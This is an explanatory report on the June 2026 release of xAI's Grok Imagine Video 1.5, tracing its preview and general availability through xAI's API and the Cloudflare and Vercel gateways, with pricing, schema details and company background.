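# Grok Imagine Video 1.5: from preview to general availability, June 2026

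## What Grok Imagine is and how AI video models are released

Grok Imagine is an AI tool for making images and short videos from xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk started in 2023. It shares its name with xAI's chatbot, Grok. A user supplies a written description, a picture or an existing video and gets back a clip of a few seconds, which can include dialogue, sound effects and music. In June 2026, xAI released Grok Imagine Video 1.5, a model (a trained program) that generates these clips. At launch, it could only animate still images.

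Most people use Grok Imagine by typing what they want into grok.com, the social network X or the Grok phone app. Developers instead write programs that send requests to xAI's computers, and they pay for each clip. Consumer use is very heavy by xAI's own count, which TechSpot (2026) reported as 1.245 billion videos in the thirty days before 2 February 2026, or roughly 480 a second. On that day xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, which brought ten-second clips to the apps.

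xAI built Grok Imagine into the social network X, so users can make a clip and post it in the same place, while Google, OpenAI and Runway offered their video generators as separate products or through developer interfaces. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, connects this integration with abuse in late 2025, when X users used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Several countries opened investigations or imposed bans, and the abuse continued after xAI had promised to deal with it.

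### The company and its names

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, the same day Grok Imagine 1.0 came out. xAI already owned X, so the deal put rockets, the Starlink satellite network, the Grok chatbot and the social network into one company (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). SpaceX did not disclose the terms. Musk's stated reason was the cost of computing, and he expected data centers in orbit to become the cheapest source of it within two to three years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not share that forecast.

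SpaceX went public on 12 June, nine days after xAI announced the preview of Video 1.5 and four days before the full release. Musk had already said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business under the name SpaceXAI, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). The formal change came on 6 July, when the company posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" (Gizmodo, 2026).

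That name lasted three months. On 4 October, Musk agreed to a user's suggestion of "SpaceXSI" after President Trump called for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Six days later, Musk posted a screenshot of the company's account under the name "SpaceX Super Intelligence", according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻.

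The company's name changes make its own records slightly misleading. The November 2026 copy of SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the log of changes to its developer service, uses the newest name even in entries from 2024, when no such company existed. The service is still called the "xAI API". When Video 1.5 came out in June 2026, the announcements used the name xAI.

By July the company was leasing computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the release of the Grok 4.5 language model. Axios expected the company to face a choice between that income and its own models. In November it laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, around 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

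### How a developer orders a clip

In image-to-video, the user supplies a picture that becomes the opening frame, and the model generates what follows. For example, a customer of a firm that sells animated greeting cards might upload a photograph of a garden and ask for the roses to sway and the camera to drift closer. In text-to-video, the user supplies only a written description, such as a dog running through sunflowers, and the model generates the dog, the field and the light as well as the movement. Image-to-video gives the firm more control because it knows what the first frame will look like before it pays for the clip.

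The firm's website sends requests directly to xAI's computers so that an employee doesn't have to open Grok for each order. It does this through an API (application programming interface), a standard way for one program to request work from another. The website sends the photograph's web address, the written instructions, the clip's length and resolution, and the exact name of the model. Video takes too long to generate for an instant answer, so xAI returns a request number, which the website uses to check whether the clip is finished and then collect it. TestingCatalog (2026) described this procedure when the service opened. Developers can use xAI's ready-made code to handle the repeated checking.

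A gateway is another layer between the website and the model. The card firm might use one company's model to write verses and xAI's to animate pictures, which would ordinarily mean two accounts, two bills and two sets of records. With a gateway, the firm sends every request to one place and gets one bill. The gateway passes each request to the right provider, which still runs the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a gateway called AI Gateway. According to PPC Land, it combines billing across providers, logs each request and its cost, stores answers to reuse for repeated requests, and limits how many requests a program can send.

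Providers often release a model to customers as a preview before they consider it finished. The card firm could use the preview to animate a few test cards, knowing that the model may change. At general availability, the provider offers the model as a standard product, and the firm can more sensibly use it for cards that customers buy.

Little visibly changed between the two stages of Video 1.5. xAI's documentation renamed the model from `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview` to `grok-imagine-video-1.5`. Prices and rate limits stayed the same, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded. The sample programs in xAI's two announcements are identical apart from the model's name. Neither post defines "preview" or "generally available", or promises anything about reliability or how long the model will remain on sale, so the labels mainly indicate the provider's confidence in the model.

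Models are also retired, sometimes without breaking customers' programs. On 2 September 2026 the company gave two months' notice that it would retire an image model, `grok-imagine-image-quality`. From 2 November it redirected requests for the old name to a newer model at a lower price, so customers who did nothing still got images.

### The January 2026 service

Video 1.5 joined a developer service that was about four months old. SpaceXSI dates the release of video generation in the API to 28 January 2026, and xAI promoted it on X the next day. The first model, `grok-imagine-video`, could make a clip of up to 15 seconds from text alone or from a starting image. It could also edit a customer's existing video by following a written instruction, such as to remove an object or restyle a scene. The edited clip was the same length as the original.

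The first model could also extend a video by continuing it from its last frame. Cloudflare's catalogue page for the model, *Grok Imagine Video*, lists generation, editing and extension together. However, extension may have arrived after January. TestingCatalog's report on the launch covered generation and editing but did not mention extension, and the release log has no separate entry for it.

xAI pitched the service on speed and cost as much as on picture quality. Its early partners had told it that good pictures were of little use if each attempt took too long or cost too much, because a usable clip typically needs many attempts. A customer changes the wording, generates again, compares the results and starts over. A developer paying $4.20 per minute of output, the first model's price, would pay for the rejected attempts too. About how the model worked xAI disclosed nothing, according to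 *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, so outsiders could judge it only by its output.

xAI planned from the start for other companies to build the model into their products. TestingCatalog reported that Fal, ComfyUI, InVideo, Flora and HeyGen were building it into theirs. xAI also described its API as compatible with OpenAI's, which should make switching easier for developers.

Over the following months xAI added features useful to business customers. From 15 March developers could submit video requests in large batches. From 30 April each response included its exact cost. On 10 June, a week into the preview of Video 1.5, xAI let developers save finished clips to its file storage and use stored files as inputs, so they didn't have to upload the same picture for each request or make it public. Links to clips made in batch jobs, by contrast, expired after an hour.

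### OpenAI leaves, xAI stays

Between the January launch and the June release, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, one of the best-known competing video generators. The announcement came on 24 March 2026, six months after OpenAI launched a standalone Sora app. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) that OpenAI was also winding down a partnership with Disney. Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

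The decision covered developers as well as app users. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) linked it to growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would continue researching how to simulate the physical world, with robotics as the aim. OpenAI later set 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for the API, according to TechInformed (2026).

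Anyone building on a video model can learn from how little warning there was. On 12 March, twelve days before the announcement, OpenAI had expanded the Sora API with longer clips, 1080p output, video extensions and batch processing. On 19 March it had added an editor to the phone app. Developers could have mistaken this steady flow of new features for evidence of commitment. API customers did at least get six months' notice, which gave them time to move.

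Musk replied the day after OpenAI's announcement, writing "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and "We are doubling down," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). Ten weeks later, xAI announced the preview of Video 1.5. On OpenAI's timetable, the Sora app had closed by then but the API still had more than three months left, so developers looking for a replacement were a plausible audience. However, The Decoder's report on the preview named Seedance and Google's Veo as models it now had to compete with.

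### Where the preview appeared, and when

xAI announced the preview on 3 June in *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), a post that sent developers to its own API. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and runs a gateway of its own, offered the model on the same day: Chitgopekar, Korman and Zheng (2026), in *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on AI Gateway*, advertised it at xAI's price with no added platform fee.

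Cloudflare's gateway was one of several ways to reach the preview, which was first available through xAI's own API. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* is a catalogue page with sample code for calling the model. *Grok Models on Cloudflare AI Gateway* (2026), a blog post by the online shop BASENOR, dates xAI's post about the arrangement to 3 June and Musk's to 4 June. The second date matches a LatestLY news report, *xAI Deepens Partnership with Cloudflare* (2026).

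| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 May | Release date of the preview in Vercel's catalogue |
| 3 June | xAI announces the preview in its own API |
| 3–4 June | xAI and Musk announce Grok models on Cloudflare's gateway |
| 16 June (17 June UTC) | General availability in xAI's API |
| 31 July | xAI logs text-to-video, reference-to-video and 1080p for Video 1.5 |

Vercel lists 30 May as the preview's release date, four days before xAI or Vercel announced it in the posts above. That date may identify the model version rather than the day customers could first use it.

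The two mid-June dates differ because of time zones. xAI dated its announcement, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), 16 June. The documentation changed at 04:17 UTC on 17 June, which was still the evening of 16 June in California.

The July entry lists two new kinds of input: text without a starting image, and reference pictures, which guide how a person or object looks without having to serve as the opening frame. It also lists 1080p, a higher resolution than the preview's 720p. But the log doesn't reliably show when a feature first worked. It has no entry for the preview or general availability, the two main events of June, so 1080p could well have reached developers before 31 July.

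## The preview in xAI's own API

xAI announced the preview on 3 June 2026 in a few short paragraphs and a sample program. A developer supplied one still image and a written description of the motion, and the model returned a clip at up to 720p. xAI told developers to describe the camera move, the pacing and the sound in the same text. It promised that the clip would keep the detail and lighting of the original picture. It also recommended the model for sequences, in which a developer animates several stills and chains the clips into a longer scene.

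xAI left out a good deal that a developer would want to know, such as the maximum length of a clip. The Context's *xAI Ships Video Generation as an API, Not Another Consumer App* (2026) warned readers against several claims then circulating, including 15-second clips and synchronized audio, because xAI had confirmed neither in its post. That was a fair reading, but both claims were correct. Runware, another company that sells access to AI models, listed preview clips of up to 15 seconds, and Chitgopekar and colleagues advertised synchronized audio at Vercel on launch day.

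The preview required a starting image. lidge-jun's *Video Generation* reports that live requests with text alone or with reference images returned errors. But Vercel's catalogue illustrates the preview with a text-only request about a mountain lake at sunrise. Going by those tests, that request would have failed in June.

### The model's two names

The model had the identifier `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview` and a dated alias, `grok-imagine-video-1.5-2026-05-30`. The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* gives the alias, citing xAI's page for the model. The date matches the release date in Vercel's catalogue, which makes it more likely that 30 May identifies the model version.

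Providers commonly use dated names so that developers can stay on one version when the undated name moves to a newer one. If the greeting-card firm had approved its test cards on the 30 May version, it would want to be sure it was still getting that version a week later.

### The sample request

xAI wrote its sample in the programming language Python. The opening lines load xAI's software kit and read the customer's secret key from the computer's settings. The key tells xAI which account to bill. A single command, `client.video.generate`, then sends five settings:

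| Setting | Value in the sample | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `prompt` | A slow move towards a helmet on a battlefield, with embers drifting and the crest stirring | Describes the motion |
| `model` | `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview` | Selects the model |
| `image_url` | The web address of a file called `helmet.jpg` | Supplies the opening frame |
| `duration` | `10` | Sets the length in seconds |
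| `resolution` | `720p` | Sets the size of the picture |

The last line prints the web address of the finished clip.

The picture already shows the helmet, so the prompt barely describes it and is almost entirely about what should change. By contrast, xAI's *Video Overview* has a text-to-video example for the older model in which the prompt has to describe everything, including the red dunes of Mars and the unfamiliar constellations overhead.

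The picture given in `image_url` must already be at an address that xAI's servers can reach, so The Context advised developers to plan for image storage before they plan for video. From 10 June, xAI's own file storage could host the picture.

Duration and resolution are worth setting explicitly. As of November 2026, xAI's developer guide, *Video Generation*, lists defaults of eight seconds and 480p. The sample doesn't set an aspect ratio and doesn't need to, because an image-to-video clip takes the proportions of its starting picture. To get a vertical clip for phones, a developer has to start with a vertical picture.

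### From request to finished clip

The single command in the sample also waits for the clip, which can take several minutes. During that time the program polls the server, meaning it repeatedly sends the request ID to check the clip's status. The server returns `pending` while the model is working, `done` when the clip is ready and `failed` if something went wrong. xAI's sample code from May also handled a fourth status, `expired`.

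By default, xAI's Python kit checks once a second whether the video is ready and times out after ten minutes. Developers who don't use the kit have to write their own polling loop, and xAI's example waits five seconds between checks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average of 110 seconds per clip for Grok Imagine 1.0, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. At that speed, the example loop would check about 22 times before the video was ready.

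xAI rejects a request immediately and creates no job if the key is wrong, the model doesn't exist or the customer has sent too many requests. Other errors appear only when the program polls. In the November guide, xAI uses the same error code, `invalid_argument`, for an unusable picture and for content that its moderation system blocks, so the code alone doesn't show whether to replace a broken file or drop the request. If the service is overloaded, the code is `service_unavailable` and the program should try again later.

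When a job succeeds, xAI returns a temporary link to the clip. It advises customers to download the file promptly if they want to keep it. The card firm shouldn't email that link to its own customers, because it could stop working before they open the card.

### Building a 30-second scene

Each request produces one clip, and xAI's sample doesn't join clips. The Decoder accurately reported that users could stitch multiple shots into longer scenes, but developers had to do the stitching themselves.

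Suppose the card firm wants a 30-second birthday scene. It could divide the scene into three ten-second shots: a child comes through a garden gate, friends gather around a table, and the child blows out the candles in close-up. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. The firm prepares three stills with the same child, clothes, afternoon light and frame shape. Most of the visual consistency has to come from this step, because the model sees only one of the pictures in each request.
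2. It sends three requests, each with its own picture and description of the motion, and gets three request IDs. No shot depends on another, so all three can run at once. If each takes two minutes, the firm waits about two minutes instead of six.
3. Someone watches the results. If the candles look wrong, the firm repeats only that shot.
4. The firm downloads the clips and joins them in order with an editing program such as FFmpeg.

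The model creates the audio for each clip separately, so background music would probably change at every cut. The firm could avoid this by laying one piece of music over the finished scene.

This method suits a scene with cuts. For one unbroken shot, the firm could use the last frame of each clip as the starting picture for the next. Ethan He, who helped build Grok Imagine at xAI and has since left, said in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* that this sometimes works, but the picture gets worse after a few repetitions. Voices can also change because the model receives only that one frame from the earlier clips. The work is slower too, since the firm must finish each clip before starting the next, and replacing the second clip means making the third again.

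Generating all 30 seconds at once would avoid the joins, but long videos take a lot of computing. He said five seconds of video came to 50,000 or 60,000 tokens in Cosmos, a video model he had worked on at the chip company NVIDIA. Tokens are the small units of data that such a model processes. At that rate, a 30-second scene would need 300,000 to 360,000. The computing required is a plausible reason for xAI's own 15-second limit, which the company hasn't explained.

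By November, xAI let developers using Video 1.5 set the last frame of a clip as well as the first. The card firm could then prepare four stills and have the model generate the three clips between them. Each clip would end on the clean still that opens the next, which should prevent the gradual loss of quality that He described.

### Limits, regions and the route through Vercel

The preview accepted up to 60 requests a minute. With ten-second clips, a customer could order ten minutes of footage each minute. That is far more than a small card firm needs, but a popular consumer app could reach the limit quickly.

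xAI offered the preview from three regions, meaning groups of data centers, according to The Context: `us-east-1`, `us-west-2` and `eu-west-1`. AI/ML API's *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a comparison by a company that resells access to models, agrees on the request limit but lists only `us-east-1`. The longer list is probably right for xAI's own service, since The Context was reporting from xAI's model page.

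xAI already had a heavily used consumer product when it released the preview, and a faster version of Video 1.5 reached the Grok apps two weeks later. The order of these releases is therefore weak evidence for The Context's view that xAI made a strategic choice to sell to developers while Sora and Veo competed for users.

Developers could also reach the preview through Vercel's gateway from the first day. They put `xai/` in front of the model's name, and the gateway handled the polling. The sample by Chitgopekar and colleagues also generates the starting picture, a step that xAI's sample leaves out. An image model, `grok-imagine-image`, first draws a white rabbit running along a New York sidewalk. The program then passes the still to Video 1.5 and prompts it to show the rabbit darting past taxis as pigeons scatter. It sends the picture inside the request, so the developer doesn't need to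 host it. Cloudflare's version of the call supplied a web address for the picture instead.

Vercel promised better audio, more realistic images and steadier faces than the earlier model, but published no measurements with the announcement. After general availability, Vercel advised customers to use the finished release for new work and keep the preview only for programs they had already tested on it.

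### What is known of the model's design

xAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, the internal design of the trained network, in its June announcements. Several websites nevertheless identified it as Aurora. Ishtiaq (2026), in *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Guide*, written for the video service ImagineArt, described an autoregressive engine of that name trained on 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. BASENOR also named Aurora, but put the training at a facility with about 555,000 NVIDIA chips.

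xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) introduced Aurora as a generator of still images. Aurora is an autoregressive model, which means it predicts each piece of its output from the ones before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. The trade publication afaqs! quoted a July 2025 post from Grok's X account announcing that video was coming through the Imagine feature, "powered by Aurora".

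The figure of 110,000 chips seems to come from the same week. According to NBC News Clone's *xAI teases Grok video generator*, an adapted copy of a news story, Musk wrote that a future "heavy duty video model" would train on 110,000 GB200s due to come online the following month. Ishtiaq gives no source, but the description closely matches Musk's statement and the Grok account's. Both are about ten months older than Video 1.5. The Grok account was announcing the first version of Imagine, and Musk was describing a model that xAI had not yet trained.

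Some evidence also points against the Aurora claim. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025) reported that Imagine had replaced Aurora, which xAI had retired that May. This conflicts with the Grok account's announcement, so it doesn't settle the matter. He told Latent Space that when he joined xAI in mid-2025, the video team had no data, infrastructure or model, and that it built Grok Imagine 0.9 in three months. This suggests the team started from scratch, although it could still have borrowed from Aurora. He declined to say how xAI trained its models or whether its image generator was autoregressive.

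He did describe diffusion, the usual method in the industry, using Cosmos as his example. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps until a picture or clip emerges. Ishtiaq tells users to put the main action early in the prompt because Aurora, by Ishtiaq's account, generates frames in order and may not act on a late instruction in time. If Video 1.5 instead uses diffusion to form the whole clip together, that reason no longer applies. Developers can test the advice without knowing the architecture by reversing the order of a prompt and comparing a few clips.

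The Aurora claim remains unconfirmed for Video 1.5. xAI has since revealed, in its November guide, how text-to-video works, a feature the preview lacked. When a customer sends only text, xAI generates a still image from it and then animates that image, without showing the customer the still.

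## The listing on Cloudflare's AI platform

Cloudflare let developers use the preview without an xAI account. On 3 June, xAI announced that its Grok models for text, audio, images and video were available through AI Gateway, billed by Cloudflare. Musk then posted "Grok on Cloudflare". BASENOR puts the two posts at 22:03 UTC and 01:30 UTC the next day, which explains why news reports give two dates, although both posts went up on 3 June in California.

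In August 2025, Chen, Kankani and Malden's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* named xAI as one of five partners whose models customers could pay for through their Cloudflare accounts. The billing service was then in closed beta, so customers had to apply to use it. In April 2026, Cloudflare put its own models and other companies' models in a single catalogue and let developers call both with the same command. On 21 May it extended this to programs running outside Cloudflare, as *Call any AI model through AI Gateway's new REST API* explains. Most of the system was therefore in place before June, and the main change was the addition of Grok models to the catalogue.

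### Where the model runs

In late May, Cloudflare's *AI* divided the catalogue into models that Cloudflare hosts itself and models marked "Proxied", for which it passes requests to an outside provider. On 3 June, Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image*, the page for one of xAI's image models, had the "Proxied" label. These labels contradict BASENOR, which took Musk's post as a sign that Grok was now running on Cloudflare's own network, and LatestLY, which reported this as fact.

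By 12 June, Cloudflare had changed the wording to "Third-party". On *Models*, the catalogue's main page, Video 1.5 had that label, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, was labelled "Cloudflare-hosted". xAI still ran the video model, so Cloudflare couldn't improve the faces it generated or keep it working if xAI's service went down. But since April, customers had been able to have Cloudflare's gateway retry a failed request up to five times.

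### Who needs an xAI key

Developers don't need a key from xAI to use the new service. Cloudflare's *REST API* says that they need no provider keys and that their Cloudflare account covers both login and billing. Noqta's *Cloudflare Partners with xAI to Bring Full Grok Model Suite* (2026), a news item from 4 June, reported this correctly, but LatestLY reported that developers still needed an xAI key.

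LatestLY may have relied on Cloudflare's instructions for an older route, in which a developer keeps a program written for xAI and replaces xAI's web address with one at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's sample code for that route reads an xAI key. Noqta gives the address of this older route but reports that no key is necessary.

Developers can still use their own keys if they have them. Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* sets out the order in which the gateway looks for a way to pay:

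1. If the request includes a key from the provider, the gateway uses it.
2. If not, the gateway looks for a provider key that the customer has stored with Cloudflare.
3. If it finds neither, it uses Cloudflare's own credentials and deducts the cost from the customer's prepaid balance.

The third step is convenient for the greeting-card firm if it has no xAI account. It could unpleasantly surprise a company that has negotiated its own price with xAI, because if the company's key were missing, the program would keep running and Cloudflare would bill for the requests. On 14 September, Cloudflare added a setting that rejects requests without a key.

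### What the gateway adds

Cloudflare charges the provider's price with no markup, but adds a 5% fee when a customer buys credit, so $100 of credit costs $105. A firm that uses only xAI could avoid the fee by buying from xAI directly. The fee makes more sense for a firm that buys from several providers.

Customers can have Cloudflare buy more credit automatically when the balance runs low. This keeps a busy website running, but it also means that an empty balance won't stop a programming mistake from sending the same request a thousand times. Cloudflare introduced spending limits on 5 June, two days after xAI's announcement, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). A customer can set a budget for a model, a provider or an individual user, and the gateway blocks further requests once the total cost exceeds it. Cloudflare's examples range from $50 a day per user on one model to $10,000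 a day for a whole gateway.

A spending limit suits video better than a cap on the number of requests, which would count a one-second test and a 15-second clip equally. However, Cloudflare said the limits are based on token use and model pricing, and work only for models with known prices, while xAI charges for video by length. Before relying on the gateway, the card firm should use a small budget to test whether it stops video requests.

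By default, the gateway logs the contents of each request along with details such as cost and duration, so the card firm's log could include what a customer wrote and the address of the customer's photograph. The firm can turn off storage of the contents and still log the other details.

A separate option, zero data retention, sends requests to versions of a provider's service that don't keep prompts or results. It doesn't affect Cloudflare's own log. If a provider has no such version, Cloudflare uses the ordinary service, so turning the option on doesn't guarantee that the provider keeps nothing. Cloudflare's page for the older video model had a zero-retention label in late August. The page for the 1.5 preview had none in late July, but the older model had none in the catalogue then either, so the difference may only reflect the dates.

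### One request from start to finish

Cloudflare's sample request for the preview starts with a still of the Milky Way and asks for a slow, serene time-lapse lasting 12 seconds. If the card firm sent this request without an xAI key, it would go roughly like this:

1. The firm's program sends the order to `/ai/run`, a Cloudflare address that accepts every kind of model in the catalogue. The order contains the firm's Cloudflare token, the model identifier `xai/grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview`, and an `input` block with the prompt, the picture's web address and the duration.
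2. Cloudflare routes the order through the firm's default gateway, which it creates automatically the first time. The gateway logs the order and applies any limits.
3. The gateway finds no xAI key, so it uses Cloudflare's credentials.
4. Cloudflare forwards the order to xAI, which generates the clip.
5. Cloudflare returns a reply with the state `Completed`, a link to the video and the key source `Unified`.

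`Unified` presumably refers to the third payment method, in which Cloudflare pays xAI and deducts the cost from the firm's credit. A program running on Workers, Cloudflare's service for hosting code, can send the same request with a single command, `env.AI.run`.

The wording of the reply comes from Cloudflare. Its page for Veo 3.1, a Google video model, shows the same `Completed` and `Unified`, whereas xAI's own API marks a finished clip `done`. The shared format helps a developer who wants to try several companies' models, since the program can read every reply in the same way. But a program written for xAI's API would need changes, because it would check for `done` instead of `Completed`.

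Cloudflare's sample has no request ID to poll with, so Cloudflare probably does the polling itself and responds when the clip is ready. If so, the firm's program would also have to keep the connection open until then, possibly for minutes, instead of polling.

The sample shows only a successful request. From 6 October, Cloudflare standardized the errors returned when the provider rejects a key. If the key belongs to the customer, the gateway returns error 401, so the customer knows to fix it. If Cloudflare's own credentials fail, the gateway returns error 503, the usual code for an unavailable service, because the customer can't fix them.

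### The published schema

Cloudflare publishes a schema for each model. For the 1.5 preview, the main fields were:

| Field | Permitted values | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `_operation` | `generate`, `edit`, `extend` | Whether to make a new clip, change an existing one or continue it |
| `duration` | 1 to 15 | Length in seconds |
| `aspect_ratio` | Seven choices: square, or 16:9, 4:3 and 3:2, each either horizontal or vertical | Shape of the picture |
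| `resolution` | 480p, 720p | Level of detail |
| `size` | 848x480, 1696x960, 1280x720, 1920x1080 | Width and height in pixels |

The last two rows are inconsistent with each other. The highest listed resolution is 720p, which is 1280x720 pixels in widescreen, but the largest listed size is 1920x1080, which is 1080p and has 2.25 times as many pixels. The 1696x960 option, exactly twice the width and height of the smallest, is also larger than 720p.

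In June, xAI offered the preview at up to 720p, so the two larger sizes probably didn't work as listed. The schema only describes which requests Cloudflare will accept, and xAI could still reject an oversized request or return a smaller clip. Vercel's list for the older video model is more believable because it has only two sizes, 854x480 and 1280x720, which Vercel says correspond to 480p and 720p.

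All four of Cloudflare's sizes are also widescreen, while most of the permitted aspect ratios aren't. A developer could request a vertical 9:16 clip at 1920x1080, and the list of fields doesn't specify which setting would take precedence. The safest course was to set `resolution`, leave out `size` and check the dimensions of the finished file.

### Signs of a reused schema

Cloudflare most likely reused the schema from the older `grok-imagine-video`, which would explain the mismatch. Cloudflare's page for that model lists the same three operations, range of lengths, seven aspect ratios, two resolutions and four sizes, in the same order. Both descriptions also contain the phrase "Generates, edits, and extends videos from text and image inputs".

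Cloudflare did adapt other parts of the page. It classified the preview as image-to-video and the older model as text-to-video. The preview's sample includes a starting picture, while the older model's samples use only text. Cloudflare evidently knew that the new model needed a picture. But the schema doesn't mark the picture, or any other field, as required, so a developer who left it out would get no warning from the schema.

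This is an inference, and there may be a more innocent explanation. xAI sells several video models through one API, and Cloudflare may have described the fields the API accepts without working out which ones each model supports. That would also explain why no field is required, since a request to edit a video needs different inputs from a request to animate a picture. Either way, the schema is poor evidence of what the preview could do, and the presence of `edit` and `extend` doesn't establish that it could edit or extend videos. The 15-second maximum also calls for some caution, although Runware's separate listing gives the same limit.

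### When the listing appeared and what became of it

Cloudflare's changelog has no entry for the xAI announcement, but copies of the catalogue narrow down the date. On 26 May the catalogue listed 137 models, and none of the newest were from xAI. On 3 June the page for Grok Imagine Image was online. By 12 June the catalogue listed 182 models, including the 1.5 preview.

Noqta's report of 4 June already lists the preview among the models on Cloudflare, which suggests that it was there from the start or very soon after. BASENOR's rundown from around the same time mentions only the older video model, possibly because Cloudflare added the preview in a second batch. In the 12 June copy of the catalogue, the preview appears beside xAI's voice models, and entries from several other companies separate this group from the older Grok models. That order points to a second batch if the catalogue runs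 from newest to oldest, as its sorting option suggests.

xAI dropped "preview" from the model's name on 17 June, but Cloudflare's catalogue still listed it as `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview` on 26 July. The model's own page on Cloudflare still used that name on 27 July, 40 days after xAI's change. Vercel had listed the finished model by 25 June.

Cloudflare was still updating other parts of its catalogue. The July copy lists 204 models, including new video models from Alibaba and Runway, and in August Cloudflare added another xAI model, the language model described in its *Grok 4.6*. Perhaps the old name still worked and nobody saw a reason to change it. If xAI had redirected that name to the finished model, Cloudflare's customers might already have been using it without knowing.

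It is unclear whether Cloudflare ever listed the finished model under its own name. A developer who needed that exact version and didn't want to wait could probably have used an xAI key with Cloudflare's older route, which uses xAI's own model names. This would have required opening an xAI account, which the June arrangement had made unnecessary.

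## General availability in the API and the Fast model in the apps

On 16 June 2026, xAI announced two releases in one short post. Developers got `grok-imagine-video-1.5`, the finished version of a model that had been in preview for thirteen days. Grok users on the web and phones got Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Fast, which mainly offered a shorter wait. The two are easy to confuse because xAI described both as its "best image-to-video models yet" and listed their improvements together.

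### Three dates for one release

News reports date the release to 16, 17 or 18 June. xAI dated its own post 16 June. *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, in The Tech Outlook, reproduces xAI's announcement on X with the date 17 June. Hong, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, gives 18 June, but that is only the day the Japanese site Gigazine covered the release.

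The first two dates differ because of time zones, and the documentation log kept by Tech Dev Notes narrows down the time of the change. Its entries tend to fall at 17 minutes past an even hour, so the site probably checks for changes every two hours. It recorded the new name at 04:17 UTC on 17 June, after an entry at 02:17. If it does check every two hours, xAI edited the documentation between 7:17 and 9:17 p.m. on 16 June in California. For records kept in UTC, the right date is 17 June.

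### What changed for developers

Prices and rate limits did not change, and the greeting-card firm could switch from the preview to the finished model by changing the model name in one line of its program.

It is less clear whether the model changed too. xAI compared Video 1.5 with an unnamed "previous model" and never with the preview. At least one of the listed improvements was already in the preview. xAI's June post says the model generates sound and picture in the same pass, and Vercel describes the preview in nearly the same way. The list therefore probably covers all the changes from the older `grok-imagine-video` to version 1.5, most of which preview customers already had.

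xAI could still have adjusted the model during those two weeks without mentioning it. A developer could have looked for a difference by sending the same picture and prompt under both names. One clip from each wouldn't have been enough, since a video model usually gives a different result every time, even for an identical request.

Many of the samples and links in xAI's documentation still used the older model for about six weeks after Video 1.5 became generally available. On 1 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that xAI had switched them to `grok-imagine-video-1.5` and, at the same time, documented text-to-video and 1080p for that model. The delay makes sense because until then the older model could do things that Video 1.5 couldn't, so it was the better choice for a general guide.

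### What became of the preview

Hong, citing Gigazine, reported that xAI had discontinued the preview and that API customers would use the finished model instead. The preview stage did end, but the evidence suggests that programs still requesting `grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview` would keep working, contrary to what a developer might infer from the report.

Other companies kept listing the old name, Vercel until at least 8 July and Cloudflare until late July. These listings are weak evidence that the name still worked, because a reseller can easily leave a dead entry in a catalogue, although customers would presumably have complained if the model returned only errors.

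xAI's own documentation is better evidence. In late November, the web address for the preview's page showed xAI's page for `grok-imagine-video-1.5`, which has a field for aliases. xAI apparently treats the old name as another name for the finished model. A web page can redirect readers without the API doing the same for programs, so this doesn't quite settle the matter.

The company also announces actual retirements differently. When it withdrew a coding model in November, it wrote that "`grok-build-0.1` reached end of life on November 19, 2026" and that the API no longer served it, according to Releasebot's *xAI Release Notes* (2026). It gave no such notice for the video preview in either the June post or the documentation change logged that night.

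xAI most likely ended the preview and kept its name as an alias for the finished model. This is convenient for customers, but it could have moved the card firm to the new model without warning. The firm would do better to switch to the new name itself and recheck a few cards when it does.

### Video 1.5 Fast

xAI released Fast on grok.com/imagine and in the Grok apps for iPhone and Android. Its June post didn't limit the model to particular subscriptions. By contrast, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), when xAI added image and voice references on 31 July, it started with two paid plans in the United States and promised the other plans access within days.

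A faster model is more useful in an app than in an API. An app user watches the screen until the clip appears and then decides what to try next, whereas the card firm's program can send its requests and do other work in the meantime. Hong similarly read the two versions as an attempt to widen developer access while making the service feel faster to ordinary users.

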